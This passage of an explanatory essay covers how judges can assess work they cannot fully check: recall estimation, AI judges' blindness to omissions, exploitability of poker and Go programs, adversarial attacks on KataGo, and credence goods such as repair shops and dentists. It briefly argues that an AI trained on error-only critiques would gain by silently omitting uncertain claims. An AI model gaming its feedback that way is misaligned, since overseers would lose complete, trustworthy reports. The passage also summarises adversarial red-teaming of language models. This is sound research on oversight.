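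Even if a sample contains no relevant documents, the search may have missed some. If a share p of the pile is relevant, the chance that all 1,500 sampled documents are irrelevant is (1 − p)<sup>1500</sup>. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.2%, so up to about 200 relevant documents may still be missing. For the search that found 1,000 relevant documents, recall is then at least 83%. But if a search found only 50, recall could be as low as 20% with the same sample result.

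In a patent dispute over neck-worn fans, an order required the plaintiff to redo some of its document production and run an elusion test, which samples the discarded documents to estimate how many relevant ones were missed. According to FindLaw, a sample of 2,397 documents contained two that the plaintiff should have handed over, or about 830 per million.

The test is reliable only if the person reading the sample recognises what matters and the documents counted as found are relevant. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only the discarded documents can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling those that reviewers accepted. If 200 of the 1,000 accepted documents in the example were irrelevant, recall would be 800 out of 1,800, or 44%.

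An elusion test is also much better at estimating how many documents are missing than at finding an important one. If the discarded pile contains a single decisive document, a sample of 1,500 has only a 1.5% chance of including it.

### Comparing two searches

Another method, capture–recapture, needs no sample of the discarded pile. Two people search separately, and the judge counts how many of their finds match. Suppose the first finds 60 relevant items and the second finds 50, with 30 in common. The second searcher found half of the first searcher's items. If that is also their success rate overall, their 50 items are half of all that exist:

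total = 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100.

Together they found 80 different items, so about 20 remain to be found. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses this method to estimate how many infections the reporting system missed. *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* applies it to systematic reviews, which are meant to include every relevant study on a question.

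The calculation requires the two searches to be independent. Searches by two copies of one AI model are not independent, because the copies tend to use the same search terms and overlook the same items. Suppose 100 items exist and the copies again find 60 and 50, but with 48 in common. The estimated total is 60 × 50 ÷ 48, or 62.5. Together the copies found 62, so the search looks complete although 38 items are missing.

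Using unrelated searchers doesn't fully solve the problem if some items are hard for everyone to find. Suppose 60 of the 100 items are easy, and each of two searchers finds 90% of these but only 5% of the other 40. Each finds about 56 items, with about 49 in common, which gives an estimated total of 64. Together they find 63, but nearly all the hard items are still missing. Shared difficulty caused the same problem for separately written flight-control programs.

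Repeated attempts by one model tend to miss many of the same items. When Chen and colleagues had models list all the items that met a specification, 16 lists from one model together contained only about 80% of the right items. If each list had independently included even a quarter of the right items, the 16 lists together would have contained about 99% of them.

### Noticing missing text

Omissions are easiest to find when the judge has the complete original. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 AI models a poem, a sequence of numbers or a set of code changes, along with a copy with about a tenth of the lines or numbers removed, and asked them to list what was missing. The best average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 71.2%, and no model exceeded 40% on the code changes.

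The researchers also tested three of the models on finding lines added to poems. All three scored nearly 99.5%, compared with between 30% and 74% when lines were missing. Placing a marker at each gap improved results considerably, which supports the researchers' explanation that a gap gives a model nothing to direct its attention to. These models date from early 2025. An ordinary program can compare two texts line by line without error, so a model that can run code need not have this weakness.

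A program can't detect omissions by matching words when the original and the copy are worded differently. AI "scribes" listen to medical consultations and write the notes, and in three published audits omissions made up 54% to 86% of their errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges could catch errors in such notes by comparing them with the transcript. Each test used a pair of notes that differed by one error and recorded whether the judge scored the flawed note lower, which guessing would achieve 50% of the time. Eight versions of the judge did so 79% to 94% of the time when the flawed note contained an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing.

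Rewording the instructions helped little. Giving the judge more room to reason raised one version from 57% to 67% on a smaller set of pairs. Splitting the task helped most, bringing the result to 79% on the same pairs. One AI call listed the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and a later step checked whether the note contained each fact. The lists averaged 39 facts, so this check repeats part of the scribe's work.

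Even so, most omissions went undetected. A more elaborate version of this method, designed to flag only critical facts, caught 24.6% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete ones. Another method, which made the list and did the checks in a single call, caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. *One note in three* (2026), a companion study, reports that both methods miss an omission if the same content appears elsewhere in the note. For example, the examination section may leave out a finding that the conclusion mentions.

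People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages caught omissions about as often as other errors, though they caught only about a quarter to a third of each. The task was different, so the comparison is loose.

### Critics that find errors more easily than gaps

Early work on critique assistance didn't settle whether it helps with omissions. In the 2022 OpenAI study that Leike cites, William Saunders and colleagues had a model criticise summaries of short passages. A summary can fail by leaving out a relevant point, and a reviewer can confirm this by finding the point in the passage. But the 50% increase in flaws found doesn't separate omissions from other flaws. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a critic to find bugs in code, including some that people had inserted on purpose. Finding a faulty line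 is a different task from noticing a missing requirement.

Chen and colleagues tested separately how well models find wrong items and missing ones. They gave models lists of words with a particular meaning, some with two wrong words added and others with two right words removed, and asked the models to correct them. Two fairly small models caught 71% and 86% of the wrong words but restored only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. A larger model restored 37.5%, but it also proposed more than five additions for each list that was already complete according to the answer key. Some of those additions may have been right, since the answer key was a dictionary that omits some synonyms.

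A second test removed that doubt by showing the reviewer, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, all 15 candidate words and a mechanical rule, such as containing a double letter. It still noticed wrong words more reliably than missing ones. Where such a rule exists, a model can avoid the problem by writing a program. The smaller models were poor at listing every word that fitted the rule, but almost perfect at writing a short program to apply it. With extra reasoning, GPT-5.1 became about as good at making the lists as at judging single words.

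If critics mostly catch errors, training on their feedback could teach an AI to leave things out. Suppose each claim in a report has a 5% chance of being wrong. A report with 20 claims then has a 64% chance of containing at least one error, compared with 40% for a report with 10. An AI penalised only for errors would do better by dropping the ten claims it was least sure of, even if they were the most important.

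### How much AI research reports cover

Checking the facts in a report can't reveal what it left out, so researchers have compiled lists of points to check reports against. For *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) built trees of related facts by following links from Wikipedia articles. They used these trees to produce 144 broad research questions and 44,102 points that a report might cover, about 306 per question. The AI agents saw only the questions.

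Claude Opus 5 scored highest of 16 agents, with 57% on a measure that combines how many main directions a report covers with how far it follows each one. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48%. The test did not include newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

A score of 57% doesn't mean that 43% of the important material was missing, because a good report may leave out many facts that Wikipedia links to the subject, and a point covered only in part earns no credit. Part of the score may also reflect similarity to Wikipedia. One model, Qwen3.8 Max, scored 37% with ordinary web search but 48% when the researchers had it search a fixed copy of Wikipedia, although the research procedure also differed between the two tests.

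*TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses human experts' choices as the answer key. The researchers took 72 highly cited surveys of research on language models and asked seven AI research agents to find the important papers on each topic. The best agent found 20.9% of the papers the experts had cited. The best of three newer agents found 25.1%, and the newer agents improved mainly by listing more papers.

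This recall is close to what Blair and Maron measured, but the correct answers are less certain here. The lawyers judged each missed document to be relevant, whereas two experts writing on the same topic might cite different papers. Precision was also below 30%, so a reader would at least notice that many of the agents' choices differed from the experts'. An agent with such low recall would be a poor choice as the only searcher for a systematic review, although these surveys did not aim to include every study.

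### When there is no pile to sample

These tests all compared the work with something, such as an original poem, a transcript or an expert's list. An open-ended analysis, for example of whether to approve a new drug, often has nothing similar to compare it with. An elusion test samples the rejected items to look for ones that should have been kept, so it can't find a consideration that nobody thought of. Before the trial of drugs that suppressed premature heartbeats, a reviewer could have read every document the drugs' supporters had rejected without learning that the drugs would kill patients.

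Capture–recapture looks more promising because it can estimate how many considerations matter from the overlap between two analysts' lists. But the estimate depends on what counts as a match. If each analyst lists ten considerations and five match, the estimated total is 20. If a stricter judge accepts only three matches, it is about 33. Both analysts are also likely to list the obvious considerations and miss the obscure ones, which makes the estimate too low. Even an accurate total would count a minor inconvenience and a fatal side effect equally.

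A second list is still useful for finding specific omissions. When Zhu and Lazar compared criteria written by AI models and philosophers, each group had thousands of points that the other lacked. A judge can get some of this benefit by writing a list before reading the report, as the better method for checking medical notes does by listing the facts before looking at the note. This stops the report from influencing what the judge looks for, but the judge still won't catch a point that both they and the author missed.

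The judge can also use the list to estimate roughly how much the report covers. If the report includes all five considerations on the list, the judge can be 95% confident that it covers at least 55% of considerations of that kind, since 0.55<sup>5</sup> is about 0.05. Coverage of less familiar considerations may be lower. To be equally confident that the report covers at least 95%, the judge would need to list 59 considerations and find every one in the report. Writing that list would take much of the work that went into the report.

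## Strategies whose quality depends on an opponent's hidden replies

An opponent may search for whatever a strategy's author missed, whereas usually nobody is trying to exploit the gaps in a report. A judge therefore has to work out how the strategy would do against the most damaging reply available, and can't rely on how it has done against the replies opponents have made so far.

The best response to a strategy is the reply that earns an opponent the most. A strategy's exploitability is how much more it loses to its best response than an ideal strategy would lose to its own best response. In an even game where one player's gain is the other's loss, an ideal strategy loses nothing on average, so exploitability is the average loss to the best response.

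### A bias towards rock

Suppose someone plays rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%, and each game is worth one point. Against an opponent who always plays paper, rock loses and scissors wins, so the player's average result is

0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 points per game.

The player breaks even against an opponent who always plays rock, and gains 0.1 against one who always plays scissors. Mixing the three can't earn the opponent more than always playing paper, so the strategy's exploitability is 0.1.

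A rock-paper-scissors player who chooses rock too often still breaks even on average against an opponent who picks at random, as would a player using any other strategy. A judge who saw only the results against that opponent, even a million of them, couldn't tell this player from a perfect one. A judge who also wrote down the moves would notice the extra rocks within a few hundred games. In more complicated games, most situations never occur twice, so counting moves is not enough.

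### Checking a poker program

In two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, finding the best reply to a program's strategy means working out the best action in every situation. The program's cards are hidden, so the judge must weigh each hand it might hold by how likely the program was to bet as it did with that hand. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) reports that the game has 9.17 × 10<sup>17</sup> states. At three billion states per second, visiting each one once would take ten years.

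They made the exact calculation feasible. For example, a program can't see its opponent's cards, so it must bet the same way whatever they are. The judge can therefore look up each of the program's decisions once and reuse it for up to 1,326 possible opposing hands. With this and other optimizations, the check took 76 processor-days, or just over a day on 72 processors.

The results below are for programs from a 2010 competition, measured in thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand. Rockhopper ranked first.

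| Program | Average loss to Rockhopper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | 3 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | 1 | 141 |
| GGValuta | 7 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | – | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | 37 | 318 |
| PULPO | 9 | 399 |
| Littlerock | 77 | 422 |

Three of the programs that lost to Rockhopper were less exploitable than Rockhopper. GGValuta and PULPO did about equally well against Rockhopper, but PULPO would lose much more to a worst-case opponent. PULPO also won a separate event that ranked programs by their total winnings against all the other entrants, so a judge who looked only at winnings would have preferred one of the most exploitable programs.

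Success against people is no better a guide. In 2008 a program called Polaris beat professional players, even though its five component strategies had exploitabilities of 227 to 264. By comparison, a strong professional aims to win about 50. Johanson and colleagues add that an opponent who didn't know a program's whole strategy in advance would be unlikely to win the full amount.

In limit hold'em, judging a strategy is much easier than producing one. Lisý and Bowling (2016) note in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* that Cepheus, the program that essentially solved the game in 2015, needed over 900 processor-years. That is more than 4,000 times the processor time of the check, although the computers differed. But the check requires the complete strategy and a game small enough to search in full.

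Checking a strategy in a simplified game instead can be misleading. Most of these programs learned from a version of poker that treats similar hands as identical. Johanson and colleagues found that as training continued, exploitability kept falling in the simplified game, but in the real game it fell at first and then slowly rose.

### When the judge can only approximate the best reply

No-limit hold'em, where players can bet any amount they have, is far too large for a program to find the best reply to a strategy. The competition version has over 10<sup>160</sup> decision points, compared with 10<sup>14</sup> for limit hold'em. Lisý and Bowling therefore wrote a simple program that looks for a good reply instead. It works out how likely its opponent is to hold each hand, then picks the bet with the highest expected gain, assuming nobody bets again.

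This program plays by the rules, so it can't win more on average than the best reply would, and its average winnings are therefore a lower bound on exploitability. It won more than 3,180 thousandths of a big blind per hand against each of four strong competition programs. A player who folds every hand loses only 750. Yet in the 2016 competition, the top three programs had beaten one another by fewer than 24 thousandths per hand in every match.

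Always folding is worse poker than these programs play, because it loses to everyone, while they beat most opponents. But the comparison shows how little their record revealed about their worst case.

A low score from such a search may mean only that the search was weak. Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that distinguished every hand but had learned only four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything. Their search won 2,403 per hand against it when allowed 56 bet sizes, but lost 536 per hand when limited to the program's four actions. The second result alone would suggest that the program had no serious weakness.

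Some researchers shrink the game so they can find the best reply exactly. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) used a version of no-limit hold'em that ends after the second of the usual four betting rounds. Anyone who uses the method in the full game still has to assume that its weaknesses are no worse there.

### An amateurish player that beats a superhuman one

In Go, players place stones on a board to surround territory, and they can capture opposing stones by surrounding them. The strongest publicly available program, KataGo, learned mainly by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

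The adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting well above the level of the best human players, yet it loses to human amateurs. It wins by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its own chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture, so its evaluation would give almost no warning.

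More thinking time helps only a little. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a high-end home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

People can use the same attack. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned it from the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that head start would almost never lose to anyone.

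In an ordinary test of strength in July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one with a two-stone head start. 凤凰网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports the result, which was a surprise because KataGo had beaten professionals overwhelmingly at that handicap. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls him the first person to defeat KataGo, which leaves out the earlier wins. Shin needed a two-stone head start to win by playing well, but a much weaker player who knew one weakness could beat KataGo while giving it nine stones, although the program and hardware were not the same in the two cases.

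Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. Years of games against strong players had not revealed it because strong players don't play like the adversary.

### Three attempts at repair

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its practice games from positions typical of the attack. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a version from May 2023. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of its games against the same network, even when KataGo searched much more deeply.

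*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether more of this training, or a different approach, would solve the problem. Each repaired program could examine 65,536 positions per move, enough to play at or above top human level.

- KataGo's version from May 2024 had practised against several known attacks. A new adversary won 56% of games against it.
- The researchers put another version through nine rounds in which an adversary looked for an attack and KataGo learned to stop it. The last adversary won 42% of games, with about a quarter of the computing power used to train the defender.
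- They also trained a Go program with a different kind of neural network, in case the original design was at fault. An adversary won 78% of games.

All three adversaries used variants of the ring attack. The variants look much alike to a human player, and novices can easily learn to defend against them. The researchers also found a completely different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

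The repairs did increase the computing power needed to find an attack, and defending against any one attack took little. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took about 18 times as much computing power as learning to stop them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work, if someone finds a way to produce them with less computing power.

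### One reply against all of them

A strategy is safe only if it withstands every possible reply, so a single successful reply proves it unsafe. Like the claim that a route is the shortest, the claim that a strategy is safe is therefore easier to refute than to confirm. The number of possible reply sequences also grows very quickly with the number of stages. If a plan has ten stages and an opponent has 20 options at each, there are 20<sup>10</sup> sequences, or about ten trillion.

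One answer is to have a second AI search for the damaging reply, so that the judge only has to confirm that it works. This applies critique assistance to strategy. Confirmation is easy in Go or poker, where the judge can play out the reply and score the result. Wang and colleagues' adversary found a weakness that had gone unnoticed through years of public use.

The same idea helps make language models safer. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained a model against an AI that tried to make it produce harmful answers. The training cut the success rates of four kinds of attack, each adapted to the model, from 45–62% to 7–25%.

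If the second AI finds nothing, though, the judge learns much less. Let p be the chance, before the search, that the strategy has a serious weakness, and d the chance that the search would find a weakness if there is one. After a failed search, the chance of a weakness is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

If there is a 50% chance that an opponent has a reply that defeats a strategy, and a search would find such a reply 80% of the time, a failed search cuts that chance to about 17%. If the search would find it only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 44%. The judge usually doesn't know how likely the search was to find a reply, and can't tell from the failure alone.

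Researchers can estimate d by trying the search on strategies with known weaknesses, though a search that does well on those may still miss an unfamiliar weakness. Lisý and Bowling did something similar with a poker player who always calls, matching every bet and never folding. The best reply is to wait for all the cards and then bet everything on any hand with a better than even chance of winning. This wins about 50 big blinds per hand with the stacks used in the competition. Their search won 49 when it could bet only in the last two rounds, 34 when it could bet from the start, and nothing when it couldn't bet at all.

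In three of the nine rounds of the Go experiments, the adversary did poorly against the newly repaired KataGo, which made those versions look robust. But the adversary from the final round beat all of them. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training.

Searches can also get stuck on one type of attack. *GPT-Red* (2026) trained attacking and defending language models against each other, and the defender became steadily more robust. But some attackers ended up using only a narrow class of attacks. A failed search by such an attacker would be weak evidence about other kinds of attack, and running more copies of it would add little to that evidence.

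Training a strategy against many different opponents is another possible remedy, and Tseng and colleagues consider it promising for Go. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such training made AI players of a fighting game harder to exploit than training in single-player mode did. But an AI trained to exploit these players learned to beat each of them more than half the time, and people could beat them fairly consistently with simple tactics.

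A failed search for a damaging reply proves that none exists only if it covered every reply. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses an exact method of this kind for games small enough to allow it. In larger games, a failed search is better understood as evidence of how much computation it takes to find a damaging reply. If an adversary finds nothing after 1,000 processor-days, an opponent who searches in the same way will probably need more than that, though one with a better method might need much less.

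*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained AI opponents to exploit Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The opponents won about 1.0 units per round early in Solly's training and about 0.25 later, so Solly had become harder for them to exploit. But 0.25 is only a lower bound on how exploitable Solly still was, because a better opponent might have won more.

### Replies that an opponent hides or saves

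A real opponent may wait before exploiting a weakness, unlike the opponent in a poker experiment, which always uses the best reply it has found. Suppose the player who favours rock plays 1,000 games for $1 each and then one game for $10,000. An opponent who has noticed the bias can expect to win $100 in total by always playing paper in the small games, and $1,000 by playing it in the large one. But exploiting the bias early could alert the player. If the chance that the player would then correct it is above 10%, the opponent can expect to win more by playing randomly until the large game. A judge who watched only the first 1,000 games would then see the player roughly break even.

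An opponent can wait to respond until the test is over. The effects of a long plan may also arrive late, but that delay doesn't depend on what the judge is doing.

A strategy can win more by waiting, even when nobody is trying to deceive the judge. Lisý and Bowling's poker search won 0.574 big blinds per hand against one strong program when it could bet from the first round, and 4.675 when it had to wait until the third. Large early bets had made the program fold before it put much money in the pot, and the search had less information about the program's cards at that point.

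Brown and Sandholm (2017) note that games with hidden information are models of auctions and security. Outside such models, the judge often can't list the possible replies, and the opponent has more ways to hide them.

An AI might negotiate the sale of a company's patents for $10 million when the company would have accepted anything above $8 million. The result would look good even if the buyer would have paid $15 million, in which case the AI gave up as much as $5 million. Only the buyer knows its limit, and a buyer who expects to negotiate again has good reason not to disclose it. The buyer may also have noticed a loosely worded clause that will matter when the contract comes up for renewal. A signed contract and a year of punctual payments would not reveal either problem.

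Exploitability is also harder to define in a negotiation. In poker, the best reply for one player is the worst for the other. But both sides can gain from a sale, and the reply that hurts the seller most, walking away, would hurt the buyer too. A judge who assumes the worst reply will be too pessimistic. To predict the buyer's best reply instead, the judge has to know what the buyer wants, which is one of the things the buyer is hiding.

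Deterrence is hard to judge because success means that nothing happens. Suppose that without a deterrent, a rival would have a 10% chance of attacking each year. Even if the deterrent were useless, there would be about a 35% chance (0.9<sup>10</sup>) of ten peaceful years. Ten such years are therefore only modest evidence that the deterrent works. If the rival is waiting ten years for a new weapon, those years are no evidence at all, because they would have been peaceful either way.

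The same applies to a computer system with no recorded break-ins. The system may be secure, or nobody may have tried to attack it. An intruder may also have got in unnoticed, or found a weakness and saved it for a time when using it would be more valuable. All of these can produce identical records, so more months without a recorded break-in may not help to tell them apart.

The owner can pay outsiders to find and report weaknesses. Checking a reported weakness is usually much easier than finding it, so this restores some of the judge's advantage. But someone who could earn more by exploiting a weakness than by reporting it has a reason to stay silent, and the most damaging weaknesses are often worth the most to an attacker.

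## Hiring specialists whose work the client cannot judge

A hired specialist may profit from what the client doesn't know, even though the two aren't opponents. A driver whose mechanic has replaced the gearbox can tell that the car runs again, but not whether a small adjustment would have been enough. Economists call such a service a credence good, a type that Michael Darby and Edi Karni described in 1973. Buyers can't judge the quality or necessity of a credence good even after receiving it, whereas they can inspect clothes before buying them and judge wine by drinking it.

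Often nobody knows yet whether a forecast is right or an untested design will work. A mechanic, by contrast, usually knows what repairs a car needs, and the driver's problem is getting the mechanic to act honestly on that knowledge.

In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) distinguish three ways a specialist can cheat a client. A mechanic overtreats by replacing a gearbox that only needed adjusting, undertreats by adjusting one that needed replacing, and overcharges by billing for a replacement after only making an adjustment. Only undertreatment leaves the driver with a car that doesn't run. Asking for the old gearbox back rules out overcharging, but it reveals overtreatment only to someone who can tell whether the part was faulty.

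### Prices that make honesty pay

Suppose a boiler has broken down. Two times in three the fault is minor, and repairing it costs the specialist €40. Otherwise it is major, and the repair costs €100. The major repair fixes either fault, but the minor repair fixes only a minor one. Only the specialist can tell which fault it is. Specialists post a price for each repair in advance.

If the client can verify which repair the specialist carried out, overcharging is impossible. If the specialist charges €60 for a minor repair and €150 for a major one, the profits are €20 and €50, so the specialist always recommends the major repair. If the major repair is priced at €110 instead, its profit falls to €10, so the specialist always recommends the minor repair, and a third of the boilers stay broken. At €120, the profit is €20 on either repair, and the specialist has no reason to lie.

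Even a specialist without competitors earns more by setting prices that make the two repairs equally profitable. A client who sees prices of €60 and €150 can work out that the bill will be €150 whatever the fault. If the specialist charges €130 and €190 instead, the client still pays €150 on average. The specialist's average profit rises from €50 to €90, because two jobs in three no longer include €60 of needless work. Competition would push the prices down to €40 and €100, but the profits on the two repairs would still be equal.

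Now suppose the client can't see what the specialist did, but the specialist is liable if the boiler still doesn't work. The specialist will do the cheapest repair that works and bill for the more expensive one. Clients expect this, so they look only at the higher price, and competition pushes that price down to the average cost of a repair, €60. At a flat €60 the specialist gains €20 on each minor repair, loses €40 on each major one, and can't earn more by lying about the fault.

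The flat price lasts only if clients stay with the specialist who diagnosed their fault. Suppose a second diagnosis costs €15, and a rival offers to repair only minor faults, for €45. Of the clients who try the rival first, two in three have a minor fault and pay €45. The rest pay €15 for the extra diagnosis and then the €60 flat price, for a total of €75. The average is €55, which is less than the flat price, so clients start with the rival. The flat-price specialists then get only major faults and have to charge €100, and one client in three pays for two diagnoses.

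In this example, a flat price can last only if a second diagnosis costs at least €40. Second diagnoses are often expensive because, as Darby and Karni noted, repairs are easier to make "while the transmission or belly is open".

| What protects the client | Cheating to prevent | Honest prices under competition | Must clients stay with the first specialist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying which repair was done | Overtreatment, undertreatment | €40 and €100 | No |
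| Liability if the boiler still fails | Overcharging | €60 for either repair | Yes, unless a second diagnosis is expensive |
| Both | Overtreatment | €40 and €100 | No |
| Neither | Undertreatment and overcharging | None | – |

These results depend on further assumptions. Clients must know what each repair costs the specialist, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer admit is a very strong assumption. Specialists must be honest when lying gains them nothing. Clients must also be alike, or specialists must compete. If clients differ, a specialist with market power may give honest advice to some and sell others the expensive repair without a proper diagnosis.

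In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2009) tested the theory in a laboratory experiment with 936 participants. Liability greatly improved outcomes, as predicted, but verifiability had only a minor effect. The difference is plausible because liability directly prohibits undertreatment, whereas verifiability works only if sellers choose the right prices and clients understand what those prices imply.

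### Telling dishonesty from error

Specialists can recommend the wrong repair because they are incompetent or because they gain from it. Researchers can separate the two causes by keeping the fault the same and changing what the specialist stands to gain.

*Insurance causes costs of services to rise* (University of Cologne, 2016) describes an experiment that Rudolf Kerschbamer, Daniel Neururer and Matthias Sutter ran with 61 computer repair shops in Austria. The researchers brought in identical computers with the same broken memory, which should take no more than half an hour to fix. On some visits the customer asked for a receipt because insurance would pay, and on the others the customer said they would pay themselves. The average bill was €128.68 with insurance and €70.17 without.

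Five of the insured customers received useless extra repairs. On the 27 invoices that listed working time, the average was 61 minutes with insurance and 33 without, and this gap accounted for about 70% of the price difference. An incompetent shop would make the same mistakes whoever was paying, so the difference between the groups is strong evidence of dishonesty. It is also a minimum estimate of the cheating, since it leaves out any that affected both groups equally.

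*On the value of second opinions* (Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar experiment in Germany, in which customers took computers with broken memory to 103 repair shops. About 26% of the shops failed to fix the fault, though an expert should need less than ten minutes to diagnose it. These failures look like incompetence because a shop gains little by returning a computer that still won't start, and the failure rate did not differ significantly between customers who told different stories. The researchers also note that almost anyone can open a repair shop.

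Dishonesty is harder to separate from error among dentists. Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, sent one test patient to 180 randomly chosen dentists in the Swiss canton of Zurich, always with the same X-ray. He had a patch of decay that had not gone through the enamel. Under Swiss guidelines, dentists should not fill such a patch, and four dentists advising the researchers reached the same view independently. Yet 50 of the 180 dentists (28%) recommended fillings. They proposed between one and six each, at an average cost of 535 Swiss francs, and together they named at least 13 different teeth.

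Dentists with more free time recommended more fillings. Those who recommended unnecessary treatment could offer an appointment within 6.2 working days on average, compared with 9.8 for the others. They may have been trying to fill empty hours, but dentists who diagnose poorly may also attract fewer patients.

The effect of the patient's appearance is better evidence that something other than error was involved. When he dressed as a student, 38% of dentists recommended a filling, compared with 20% when he wore a good suit and an expensive watch. His teeth were the same, so diagnostic mistakes alone shouldn't produce this difference. But the difference is based on only 26 recommendations, and it disappeared when he mentioned that he had also sent his X-ray to an online advice service. Greed also isn't the only possible explanation, since a dentist might fill a student's tooth early, expecting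 him not to come back for check-ups.

Estate agents sometimes sell their own homes, which allows another comparison. Levitt and Syverson (2005), in *Market Distortions when Agents are Better Informed*, found that agents' homes sold for about 3.7% more than similar homes and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. The data covered 98,000 sales near Chicago, about 3,300 of them by agents who owned the home, according to NBER's *Do Real Estate Agents Exploit their Information Advantage?* A selling agent typically keeps 1.5% of the price, so if waiting raises the price of a $300,000 house by 3.7%, or $11,100, the agent earns only about $167 more.

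Lack of skill can't easily explain the gap, since agents sell both their own homes and their clients'. Agents might own better homes in ways the data don't show, or be more patient sellers. However, the gap was larger where agents had a greater information advantage, which fits with them exploiting it. They could do so without lying, by encouraging clients to accept an early offer.

Comparing doctors with other patients gives weaker evidence of dishonesty. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Gottschalk and colleagues point out that doctors might want different care or face different prices. Honest error could also produce this difference, because doctors are better able to recognise when a surgeon overestimates the benefits of an operation and to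 decline it.

### What clients do instead of judging

A second opinion helps if it costs little compared with the treatment and the second specialist doesn't repeat the first one's mistake. Suppose 20 of 100 patients need a filling, and dentists recommend one to those 20 and to 28% of the other 80. About 42 patients are then told to have a filling, including about 22 who don't need one. If a second dentist rejects 72% of the needless fillings, a patient told to have a filling has a 38% chance of avoiding a needless one by asking for a second opinion. Needless treatment, which could include several fillings, would have cost 535 francs on average, so the expected saving is about 204 francs, compared with about 93 francs for a second check-up.

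Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that a second opinion is worth getting if fewer than 47% of patients need the treatment, or fewer than 32% if the visit also costs 50 francs in time and travel. This assumes that dentists make independent mistakes. If they tend to misread the same X-rays, the benefit is smaller.

Mentioning another opinion doesn't seem to make specialists more honest. Dentists recommended fillings 27% of the time when the patient mentioned the online service and 29% when he didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the German experiment, some customers said that another shop had already diagnosed a hardware problem. Successful repairs cost them €228 on average, compared with €189 for the other customers. Bindra and colleagues suggest that shops may have expected customers who had already been to another shop to accept any offer. If so, clients would do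 better to get a second opinion without mentioning the first.

**Separating diagnosis from treatment.** A doctor who earns nothing from selling drugs has no financial reason to prescribe too many. Gottschalk and colleagues describe an experiment in Chinese hospitals in which doctors prescribed more expensive drugs to insured patients than to uninsured ones, but only when the doctors received a share of the sale. Separation therefore seems to work well against overtreatment, but it is less practical when the second specialist has to repeat an expensive diagnosis. A specialist paid only for diagnosis may also have little reason to be thorough, a problem Dulleck and Kerschbamer leave out of their model.

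**Liability.** To hold a specialist liable, the client must notice that the treatment failed and prove it. That is easy with a boiler but often hard with an illness, because an illness may get worse despite good care. Liability worked well in laboratory experiments, but it only discourages specialists from doing too little. A specialist who can be sued for missing a major fault but not for repairing one that doesn't exist has an extra reason to overtreat.

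**Reputation.** Clients can warn one another only about what they notice. Ratings can help people avoid shops that are rude or return broken computers, but a patient who gets a needless filling may be satisfied with it. Letting sellers build a reputation had little effect in the laboratory experiment. Ratings may also be too few to be useful. On Google, 61% of the dentists in the Swiss sample had none, and 90% had fewer than three.

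A professional body can set standards that its members understand better than clients do, but someone has to check that members follow them. The Swiss dental association's guidelines are binding, yet more than a quarter of the dentists still recommended a filling. Membership in the association made no significant difference to whether a dentist recommended one.

Obeying a simpler rule was a better sign of honesty. Swiss law requires dentists to display their price level, and only 39% of the practices did. Dentists in those practices were about 16 percentage points less likely to recommend a needless filling. This is probably because dentists who follow one rule tend to follow others, not because the display makes them honest. The display would become a less useful signal if dishonest dentists learned that patients relied on it.

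A professional body could also send out test patients, which would give the judge an advantage over the dentist because the judge would already know the right answer. Suitable patients are hard to find, though. The researchers sent more than 6,000 emails and placed an advertisement to recruit one. They couldn't test for undertreatment, because that would have meant leaving a patient without treatment he needed.

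Specialists can also make their own work easier to judge, much as NuScale did when it prepared evidence for its regulator. Restorers of historic cars often photograph each step, which shows the owner what they did but not whether the work was necessary.

### What this research implies for AI

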